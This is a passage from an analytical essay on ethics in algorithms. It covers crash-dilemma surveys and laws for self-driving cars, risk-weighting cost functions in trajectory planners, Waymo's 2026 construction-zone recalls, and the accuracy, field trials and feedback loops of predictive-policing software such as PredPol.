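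In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options were worded in terms of whom the car would kill, but the third only in terms of treating lives equally. They argued that the third could just as accurately have been worded as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a further study, where they described the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for sex, fitness and status, but its support dropped by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. A narrow majority, 53.1%, now preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

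The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After playing, 585,531 users had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness and social status, the most common answer was equal treatment, though for social status this contradicted the users' own earlier choices. Each slider started roughly where the user's earlier answers implied rather than at the midpoint, which may have kept some people close to what they had chosen when they had no equal option. The researchers found a similar pattern among users who moved the relevant slider, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

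### Should surveys guide the programming?

The case for using such results can be put like this:

1. People have stable preferences about whom a car should spare.
2. Those preferences should carry weight in deciding how cars behave.
3. A car can recognise the features that the preferences are about.
4. Therefore designers and lawmakers should take the preferences into account when they decide whom cars spare.

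Awad and colleagues are more cautious than many people who cite them. They say policymakers should not base policy mainly on public opinion, but should at least know what it is.

Some preferences hold however researchers ask about them. People favour humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones, though the second preference is disputed. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equality. Hölzer suspects that Paulo and Kirchmair misread the data and that 81.6% chose equality. But according to the reply to Bigman and Gray, the number of lives was the only question on which equality was not the most common answer, at least with the original wording.

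The preference based on status disappears when people can reject it. The evidence on age is less clear, because about 80% chose to treat young and old equally in Bigman and Gray's first study, but answers given on sliders still favoured the young. Bonnefon and colleagues add that answers can change when researchers ask people to imagine themselves as passengers, as other road users, or as someone who does not know which they will be. The reply to Bigman and Gray concedes that people may not have one settled set of preferences for a survey to measure.

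Even a stable preference may be a bad guide, as Wong and Simon objected. Players' preference for sparing dogs over criminals is no reason to build cars that do the same. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan make a practical case for listening to the public in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. People who dislike a car's ethics can refuse to use it, and its safety benefits are then lost. The option to refuse gives buyers' opinions influence, but pedestrians cannot opt out of other people's cars.

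Bonnefon and colleagues suggest a more principled approach, based on work by the philosopher Julian Savulescu and others. If experts agree, policymakers should usually follow them and explain why. If experts reasonably disagree and the public does not, public opinion can decide, provided that researchers have checked it for prejudice. Paulo and Kirchmair would add human rights as a tie-breaker. On age, for example, they think a follower of Kant would forbid any distinction, while a utilitarian would favour the young because they have more years to live. Public opinion is also divided, so they would apply the right to equal treatment, which rules out using age. Hölzer questions whether this adds much, since the Kantian already gives the same answer.

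The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a car can recognise the relevant features. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, reports that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. Lin thought that facial recognition and linked databases might one day make such distinctions possible. A car that could look up pedestrians' identities would raise other objections even if it never had to choose between them in a crash.

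Bigman and Gray suggest that a car can treat people equally by ignoring or failing to detect their personal features. This works for choosing whom to hit, but not for detecting people in the first place. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, and that some groups appear too rarely in training data. So even if a company wants its cars to ignore age in a crash, its engineers may have to label children in the data and measure how often the cars miss them, to protect children as well as they protect adults.

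### The case against the analogy

Many critics accept that crashes raise ethical questions but think that the trolley problem is a poor model of them. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids describe three differences. In the trolley problem, one person makes a sudden choice, the outcome on each track is known, and legal responsibility is set aside. A car's behaviour in a crash results from decisions that many people made in advance, working with risks and uncertain estimates, and the law may hold them responsible.

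In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argues that the cases also rest on assumptions that are in tension. The car must have lost so much control that it cannot avoid a crash, yet kept enough to choose who is harmed. He adds that the problem is partly political, though the cases seem to call for a moral answer. People who disagree about ethics have to share roads, so they need a fair way to settle on rules even if no argument convinces everyone.

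Roff argues that to teach a learning car what to do in a dilemma, engineers would have to run it through similar dilemmas hundreds or thousands of times and tell it which outcomes were right. But philosophers do not agree on which outcomes are right, and she thinks neither training nor surveys can supply the answer.

Real crashes often have more ordinary causes. Nyholm (2018) describes the first crash that was clearly a self-driving car's fault, in February 2016, when one of Google's cars hit a bus in California. The crash did not involve a choice about whose life was worth more. Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to update its software. Goodall, who had helped bring these dilemmas into engineering, later warned in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that the whole field could lose standing if the public thinks the trolley problem is all there is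 to it.

Awad and colleagues defend these cases against the complaint that they are rare. They point out that nobody knows how rare they are, because drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They also argue that people should agree on a rule in advance, however seldom cars will need it. This is reasonable, but it does not show that engineers should spend much time on the rule.

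In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling argues that trolley problems help to identify the moral principles that should govern a car's behaviour, including under uncertainty. His argument does not depend on how often such cases occur. Differences between a trolley and a car do not make the comparison useless, because simple cases are meant to leave things out. Lin compares such cases to an experiment that sends spiders into space to see how they spin webs without gravity, where the fact that spiders do not normally live in space is no objection.

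The helmet case supports Keeling. The seemingly harmless instruction to "minimise expected harm" can direct a car toward the more careful rider. An engineer who learns this has a reason to change the instruction even if no car ever has to choose between two motorcyclists, because the same instruction could make cars drive a little closer to helmeted riders every day. The case does not show how much extra risk, if any, a helmeted rider should bear.

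### What lawmakers decided

Germany became the first country to give official guidance on these crashes when a government ethics commission published 20 rules in 2017. As Awad and colleagues report, Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, in line with the Moral Machine's results. Rule 9 conflicts with those results because it forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may be programmed to save the larger group. It also says that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not. Even so, Bonnefon and colleagues report that the commission could not agree on what a car should do when it must choose between its passengers and other road users.

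The ban on personal distinctions has roots in German constitutional law. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because it treated the innocent people on board as objects. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) applies the same principle of human dignity to cars. Under this principle, the state may not treat a person as a mere means or an interchangeable quantity, and all people are of equal worth. A law that allowed algorithms to choose who lives could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth less.

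Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this binding. According to Hölzer, it requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. A car may therefore hit a dog to spare a person, but it may not favor a child over a pensioner because of age.

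The law is less clear about other cases. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic, so the ban may not stop a car from saving five people rather than one. Wearing a helmet may not be a personal characteristic either. If it isn't, a car that hit a rider with a helmet rather than one without would arguably be following the law's requirement to reduce harm.

In 2022 the European Union adopted a ban similar to Germany's, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation also forbids cars to put the lives of their occupants above the lives of people outside. The German commission had failed to agree on that question. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more general aim, that self-driving cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and has no rule about whom to spare.

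Hölzer thinks a car should simply brake in most of these situations, because swerving adds dangers that the software cannot predict. Lin objects that braking hard can be the worse choice on a wet road or with a truck close behind. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems, accommodates Lin's examples by allowing a car to swerve if this is at least as safe for everyone involved as braking, and if the car would not hit another road user or force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. A car that follows this regulation cannot swerve into one person to save five, and has to brake even if it will still hit the five.

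## How driving software divides risk among road users

Every self-driving car affects other people's chances of injury through how much room it gives cyclists and how fast it passes schools, though few will ever have to choose between two victims. If a car slows from 50 to 30 km/h for the 300 metres past a school, its passengers lose about 14 seconds, and a child who runs into the road is more likely to survive. These choices are easy to overlook because usually nobody gets hurt whichever option the software takes.

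Lawmakers make a similar choice when they set a speed limit, since a lower one would save some lives but lengthen journeys. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that such limits imply how much risk a society accepts to keep traffic moving. Human drivers divide the remaining risk mostly by instinct, while engineers who write a cost function have to express that division in numbers.

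### Measuring each person's risk

The usual measure of one person's risk multiplies the probability of a collision by the severity of the harm, as Goodall's crash formula did:

R = p × H

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich calculates a separate risk for each road user on each candidate path, rather than a single total like Goodall's. Each risk is the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible). If a car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a cyclist, and the collision would cause harm of 0.8, the cyclist's risk is 0.0008.

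The Munich planner gets its probabilities from a neural network that predicts where other people will go and how uncertain each prediction is. It estimates harm from the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the point of impact. The estimated harm is much greater for the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the formula gives a sudden change of about 28 km/h in the cyclist's speed and less than 2 km/h in the car's. The researchers used American crash records to convert such changes into a probability of serious injury, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

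They left out age, sex and damage to property. They also declined to judge whether death is worse than permanent disability, so two collisions with the same chance of serious injury count equally even if one is much more likely to kill.

### Five principles in one planner

Four of the planner's five principles enter a cost function, which in simplified notation looks like this:

risk cost = b × Average + e × Gap + m × Worst − b × Discount

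- Average is the mean risk of all the road users the car has detected. Keeping it low keeps the total risk low.
- Gap is the average difference between two people's risks, and represents equal treatment.
- Worst is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely. This gives priority to the worst off, an idea the researchers take from the political philosopher John Rawls.
- Discount reduces the weight of a risk to someone who is partly responsible for it.

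Somebody has to choose the weights b, e and m. In normal driving, the planner adds penalties for discomfort and lost time to the penalty for risk and takes the path with the lowest total.

Unlike the others, the fifth principle sets a ceiling on acceptable risk. The planner rejects any path that exceeds the ceiling as long as an acceptable one remains. If the car can stay behind a cyclist, it may not make a dangerous pass, however much time passing would save. If every path exceeds the ceiling, the planner minimises only the risk cost, ignoring comfort and progress. The researchers do not say where the ceiling should be, because they think society has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

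Responsibility is the most disputable of the five. The planner can assign it to people who break traffic rules, to drivers who had room to avoid the danger, and, to a small degree, to everyone in a motor vehicle, since heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road. The researchers also hope to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop. But they acknowledge the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's objection that someone who runs into the road carelessly deserves less protection than someone who does so to escape an attacker, and a car can hardly tell them apart.

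The Discount term has the same weight as the Average term so that the car never gets a better score merely for endangering someone at fault. This works only if the designers also average the discount over all road users. Otherwise, with two people in the scene, the discount for someone whose responsibility is above 0.5 would exceed that person's share of the average, and endangering them would improve the car's score.

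### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely (path A) or swing wide toward the oncoming traffic (path B). In this invented example, path A carries a risk of 8 per 10,000 for the cyclist and 0.2 per 10,000 for the car's passenger. Path B lowers the cyclist's risk to 3 per 10,000 but raises the passenger's to 6.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
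| Total risk | 8.2 | 9 | A |
| Highest risk to one person | 8 | 6 | B |
| Gap between the two risks | 7.8 | 3 | B |
| Total risk, with the passenger's counted at 80% | 8.16 | 7.8 | B |

Path A is better if only the total matters, and path B is better if the worst-off person has priority. The last row adds a term for responsibility. If the passenger bears 20% of the responsibility because cars bring danger to the road, path B also has the better total. Any share above about 14% gives the same result. A passenger who only called a taxi might object, although the cyclist did nothing to create the danger either.

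Responsibility can also count against the cyclist. With only Average and Gap, path A scores 4.1b + 7.8e and path B scores 4.5b + 3e. The car takes the path with the lower score, so it takes path A only if b is more than 12 times e. If the cyclist has just run a red light and the planner counts only half of their risk in the average, the car takes path A once b is about 3 times e. A car whose designers made b five times e would therefore leave plenty of room for a law-abiding cyclist but pass close to one who had run the light.

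The Munich planner's version of priority for the worst off might not help choose between the paths, because it considers how severe a harm would be, regardless of how likely it is. If a collision would hurt the cyclist equally badly on both paths, and would hurt the passenger less than the cyclist, it would rate the paths equally. A risk ceiling of 7 per 10,000 would rule out path A. A ceiling of 5 per 10,000 would rule out both, and the car would have to wait behind the cyclist.

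### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenes, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. The "ethical" planner used their cost function with equal weights. The "selfish" planner minimised risk only to its own car, and the standard planner ignored risk.

In a comparison of the 100 highest risks that each planner created for each group of road users, both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish planner did, while exposing its own car to about as much. The extra risk that the selfish planner imposed on others therefore brought its passengers little benefit.

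This result is not very surprising, since a planner built to minimise a number will usually lower it. The simulated crashes were a more independent check, and in them the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They also could not test responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

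Later researchers have changed different parts of the planner. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) improves the network that predicts other people's movements. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a car by trial and error, using penalties that account for total risk, equality and concern for the worst off.

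*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises planners that calculate everyone's risk from the car's own information. This includes the car's next turn, for example, which a cyclist beside it may not know about. The proposed planner can calculate risk from any road user's point of view, and it drives more cautiously when other people would find the car's next move hard to predict.

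None of this determines what the weights should be. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on them, but also suggest that countries or even individual users might choose their own. These ideas conflict if a buyer sets the weights to favour herself, because the cyclist she passes had no say in them.

### One rule in every car

The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu (2018) worries about what happens when many cars share the same rule. The argument runs roughly as follows:

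1. Human drivers make different choices in similar situations, so the risks they shift onto others are spread around.
2. Cars that run the same software make the same choice in the same situation.
3. A slight preference in that software therefore works against the same group of people again and again.
4. This can be unjust to the group even if each choice, taken alone, looks reasonable.

A small preference in driving software can add up quickly across a fleet. Waymo's cars make more than half a million trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Suppose they pass one cyclist per trip, and passing slightly closer adds a 1 in 10 million chance of a collision. The fleet would then hit two or three more cyclists a year. None of those cyclists could show that the car had passed unreasonably close, and a court hearing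 one case at a time might never see the pattern.

Companies also have a commercial reason to favour passengers, who prefer cars that protect them above everyone else. Liu imagines a more extreme future in which some people carry "immunity devices" that make cars direct danger away from them, leaving people without the devices to bear more of the risk.

The first premise is the weakest. Human habits can also harm one group systematically. If most drivers crowd cyclists, cyclists are harmed even though the drivers share no code. A fleet's rule also has an advantage over drivers' habits, because people can inspect how much weight it gives a cyclist's safety and change it with an update, which they can't do with all the drivers in a city.

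But somebody has to look for the pattern across the whole fleet, and the company holds most of the data. Inspection is also harder if the car learned its priorities from examples. Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026 shows what inspection and correction can achieve and where they can fail.

### Waymo's cars in construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

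Elliot Slade told CBS News that the car carrying him and his fiancée through a construction zone that month had sped up among the signs and lights. Police chased the car. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, every car in its fleet that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. According to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, all of them had a defect that meant they could enter construction zones. This could happen because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it failed to recognise the zone, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

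A car may fail to recognise a construction zone, which is a factual error, or detect the zone but give too much priority to avoiding something else, which is an error of judgement. Waymo did not name the other hazards or say how many cars had made each error. Better weights would not help a car that misses the zone. In a planner like the Munich one, a worker the car has not detected adds nothing to the average risk, however heavily the designers weight it.

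Waymo's fix addressed both problems. The amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 2 July, describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car if it may be inside one. Waymo installed it across the driverless fleet between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. At the end of July, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described the return as just beginning.

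So far this supports the reply to Liu, because engineers found a bad priority and corrected it in thousands of cars within two weeks, which would be impossible with thousands of human drivers.

But the problem came back, and Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

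Waymo also updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

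Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a new recall of 4,488 cars over closed lanes. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents behind the new recall, so they don't affect its good crash record. But the incidents put road workers in danger, and the DMV acted without waiting for a car to hit one. A regulator that looked only at crash rates would have had no reason to act.

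Waymo has had similar difficulty with school buses. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped buses whose red lights were flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. A company can change a fleet's behaviour quickly but may need months on public roads to find out whether the change worked.

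The freeway ban also shifts risk among road users. It protects road crews, but Waymo still carries passengers on ordinary streets, and a trip that would have used the freeway may now take the car past pedestrians and cyclists.

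## Predicting where crime will happen

Police cannot patrol every street, so someone has to decide which residents get more protection and more scrutiny. PredPol became the most widely used software in the United States for deciding where to patrol, according to the R Street Institute. It grew out of work that the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, began around 2010, and its maker renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. PredPol ranks small boxes on a map, unlike the programs discussed later, which list individuals. Its developers published their model, which is unusual in this business, so outsiders can work out where it might fail.

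### The self-exciting model

The model comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, and a burglary seems to make others nearby more likely, partly because burglars return to places they know. Statisticians call such a process self-exciting because each event temporarily raises the chance of another.

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide a city into boxes 150 metres square and calculate this for each box:

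λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in the box at time t, and μ is the background rate, which covers whatever makes the place risky all year round. The sum adds a temporary rise for each past crime recorded in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. The expected rate jumps by θω straight after a crime, and the jump fades at a speed set by ω. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers.

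Suppose a busy street has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, or one every 50 days, and a quiet street has half that rate. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary on the quiet street raises its expected rate from 0.01 to 0.04 a day. The quiet street then ranks above the busy one for 11 days.

The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the past year's records. It starts with guesses, uses them to calculate how likely each crime is to be an aftershock of an earlier one, revises the guesses accordingly and repeats this until they barely change. Each day it puts the 20 highest-ranked boxes on a map for officers.

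PredPol's only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. Its maker said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", the news organisation The Markup (2021) reports. This doesn't follow, because people of different races often live in different places, and the records depend on who calls the police and where officers look.

### How often the forecasts come true

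Mohler and colleagues compared the software with professional crime analysts, who chose the same number of boxes by hand. In two districts of Kent, England, patrol officers did not see the forecasts, so their patrols could not affect the result. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method only on days when officers were using the other method's map. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen boxes.

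| Area | Software | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software outperformed the analysts everywhere and saved them hours of work a day. But much of its lead may come from using a full year of crimes rather than from its theory of aftershocks. The analysts did about as well as a map that simply counts the past week's crimes. In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's.

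A simple count of the past year's crimes would have been a harder baseline to beat. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) tested ten forecasting methods on old records from Pittsburgh. A 12-month average was the most accurate for places with persistent serious violence. A neural network did best only at forecasting temporary flare-ups.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that the PredPol software made in 2018 for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported.

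This sounds worse than the Los Angeles result partly because The Markup measured the share of predictions that came true, while Mohler and colleagues measured the share of crimes that were predicted. In Southwest, the software correctly predicted 46 crimes using 40 boxes a day over 117 days, or about 4,700 predictions. At most 1% of those predictions came true, compared with about 0.2% for randomly placed boxes. The software can do several times better than chance and still be wrong 99% of the time because a burglary on a given block in a given 12 hours is rare.

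The Plainfield figures therefore don't show that an analyst would have done better, but they do show that an officer can infer little from a forecast about the people she meets in a box. An officer who expects to catch a burglar there will nearly always be wrong, and someone's presence in the box is no reason to stop him.

A low hit rate also doesn't prove that the patrols are useless. The Markup explains in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) that it had to exclude every location police had visited, because a patrol may prevent the forecast crime. Of the police forces it approached, only Plainfield's supplied patrol records covering a long enough period.

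The hit rate measures only how accurate the forecast is, while a fall in crime also reflects what the patrol did. An accurate forecast prevents no crime if officers never go to the box it marks, and a good patrol may prevent crime in a box that officers would also have picked from an old pin map. Testing whether the software reduces crime requires a trial in which some patrols use it and others do not.

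### Whether the patrols reduce crime

Mohler and colleagues ran such a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether a division's officers got the software's map or an analyst's. The maps looked the same, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. They were told to "get in the box" whenever they had time.

On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this came to 4.3 fewer burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars per division per week, a drop of 7.4%. The drop with the analysts' maps was 3.5% and not statistically significant.

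The 7.4% figure compares patrols using the software with no patrols in the boxes at all. The comparison with the analysts is much less certain. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the data are too imprecise to show that the software's drop was larger.

The random draw decided which map officers used, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went there when they were not answering calls, so they probably had more time on quiet days. Quiet days would then have more patrol and less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. The researchers also had a stake in the result. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and five of the seven authors held stock in it.

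*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) describes a RAND trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence that forecasts reduced crime. Some districts used a forecasting model that the police department had built itself, while others used ordinary maps of past crime. The trial covered only six districts, so it could have missed a modest effect. The National Institute of Justice recommended that future trials make sure both groups put in the same effort and check whether the two kinds of map send officers to different places.

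*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested three ways for police to use crime forecasts. A program called HunchLab picked three cells a day, each about the size of a city block, in each of 20 police districts. The researchers randomly assigned the districts to four groups. In one group officers heard about the cells at roll-call, in another a marked car patrolled them for eight hours a day, and in a third an unmarked car did. The fourth group policed as usual, without forecasts. HunchLab varied its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring.

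Over three months, the marked cars were associated with 31% fewer property crimes in and around the cells, and the other tactics made little difference. But the estimate was very uncertain, and the true effect could have been anything from a 73% fall to a 78% rise, mainly because so few crimes happened in such small areas. In the five districts without forecasts, the equivalent areas had 68 property crimes during the trial's shifts, or about one per district per week. Cutting that by 31% would prevent about one crime every three weeks in each district, and would require a car and usually two officers on duty every day. The US Justice Department's database of evaluations, CrimeSolutions, rates the programme "No Effects" based on this one study.

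A year-long trial that began in Pittsburgh in November 2017 had clearer results. Fitzpatrick and colleagues divided each police zone in half and alternated the extra patrols between the halves every week. Predicted hot spots with extra patrols had 24 fewer homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults in total than those under ordinary policing, a difference of 25.3%. The patrols averaged only about 35 minutes per hot spot per day, and there was no sign that the crime had moved elsewhere.

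Only the foot patrols had a significant effect. City policy also required officers to engage with residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and the researchers warn that aggressive patrols could do substantial harm. The trial is good evidence for foot patrols in the right places, but weaker evidence for sophisticated forecasting, since half of the hot spots came from the 12-month average. Crime fell by a larger percentage in the neural network's hot spots, 33.3% against 23.8%, but the patrols prevented more crimes in those chosen using the average.

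None of these trials shows that complex software prevents more crime than a simple count of past crimes would. Sarasota's 2026 test of a forecasting system could help settle this if some patrols used last year's crime totals instead of the forecasts. According to the R Street Institute, a 2024 review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strictest standard, a randomised field test that also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere.

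R Street is more hopeful about risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from features of a place, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. In several cities, crime fell after police took measures tailored to the locations it identified. Cities can also use it to find remedies other than patrols, such as boarding up a vacant building that attracts burglars, which doesn't require police to stop anyone.

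### The feedback loop

Police also produce some of the records that the software learns from. If officers find drugs on a street because a program sent them there, the find becomes a reason to send them back. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes the data it later learns from. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study the loop using an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

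Suppose that two areas, A and B, have equal amounts of crime, and that a patrol in either finds a crime on 10% of its visits. A has more past crime records only because police used to go there more often. An urn holds 60 red balls for A's records and 40 black balls for B's. Each day, the police department draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officers find a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

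On average, A's share of the records stays at 60% for ever. The next find comes from A with probability 0.6, which makes its share 61/101, and from B with probability 0.4, which makes it 60/101. The expected share is therefore:

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

If officers had visited both areas equally often, 900 more finds would have brought A's share down to about 51%. The loop instead perpetuates the old imbalance. In any single run, A's share drifts depending on chance in the early finds and usually settles between 50% and 70%.

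The problem is worse if the areas differ slightly. If patrols find crime on 11% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, there is a 62% chance that the next find comes from A, which is above its current share of 60%. The same is true at every later share, so A keeps gaining. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to the area with the higher rate of finds, however small the difference. If B had the higher rate, it would eventually get all the patrols despite A's head start.

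This shift can be very slow, however. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, A's share in this example would reach 70% after about 11,000 finds and 90% only after more than 20 billion. Software that drops old records, as PredPol does, can produce the shift much faster. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues let old records fade by 1% a day and used estimated rates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods. Within 1,000 days, nearly all the patrols were going to one neighbourhood, which had only 56.7% of the crime.

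Their correction is to ignore some of the crimes that patrols find, with a larger share ignored in places that police visit more often. In the example with equal crime, 1,000 patrols would make 600 visits to A and find 60 crimes, and 400 visits to B and find 40. If the software keeps 40% of the crimes found in A and 60% of those found in B, it adds 24 records for each area, which correctly shows them as equal. Police can do this without access to the program's code, by filtering the records before they enter them.

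The correction assumes that a visit reveals crime equally well everywhere. If officers search more people per visit in A, they will find more crime there, and the filter will not remove that bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if discovery rates do not match true crime rates.

Reports from victims weaken the loop, because people can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the software gives equal weight to reports and to crimes officers find, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 56.7%. The researchers stress that some error remains, but the reports remove most of it. This again assumes that people in both neighbourhoods are equally likely to report crimes.

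### Drug crime in Oakland and burglary in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence for the loop in a real city's data is a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that the Oakland police had recorded. They chose drug crimes because health surveys can be used to estimate drug use without relying on police records.

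Police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). The predictive policing algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed that these patrols would find more crime, the algorithm targeted the same places even more heavily.

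Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home, where the survey-based estimates place them. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, so homes are a reasonable guide. She adds that any sensible model would have made similar predictions from the same records, and she is right that the argument doesn't depend on PredPol. But no officer patrolled Oakland according to these forecasts, so the simulation shows only what could happen with such data.

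In the Los Angeles trial, Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days with the software's map and days with an analyst's, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Police made roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the software's days, but so many more crimes happened there that arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of the three authors were directors of PredPol at the time.

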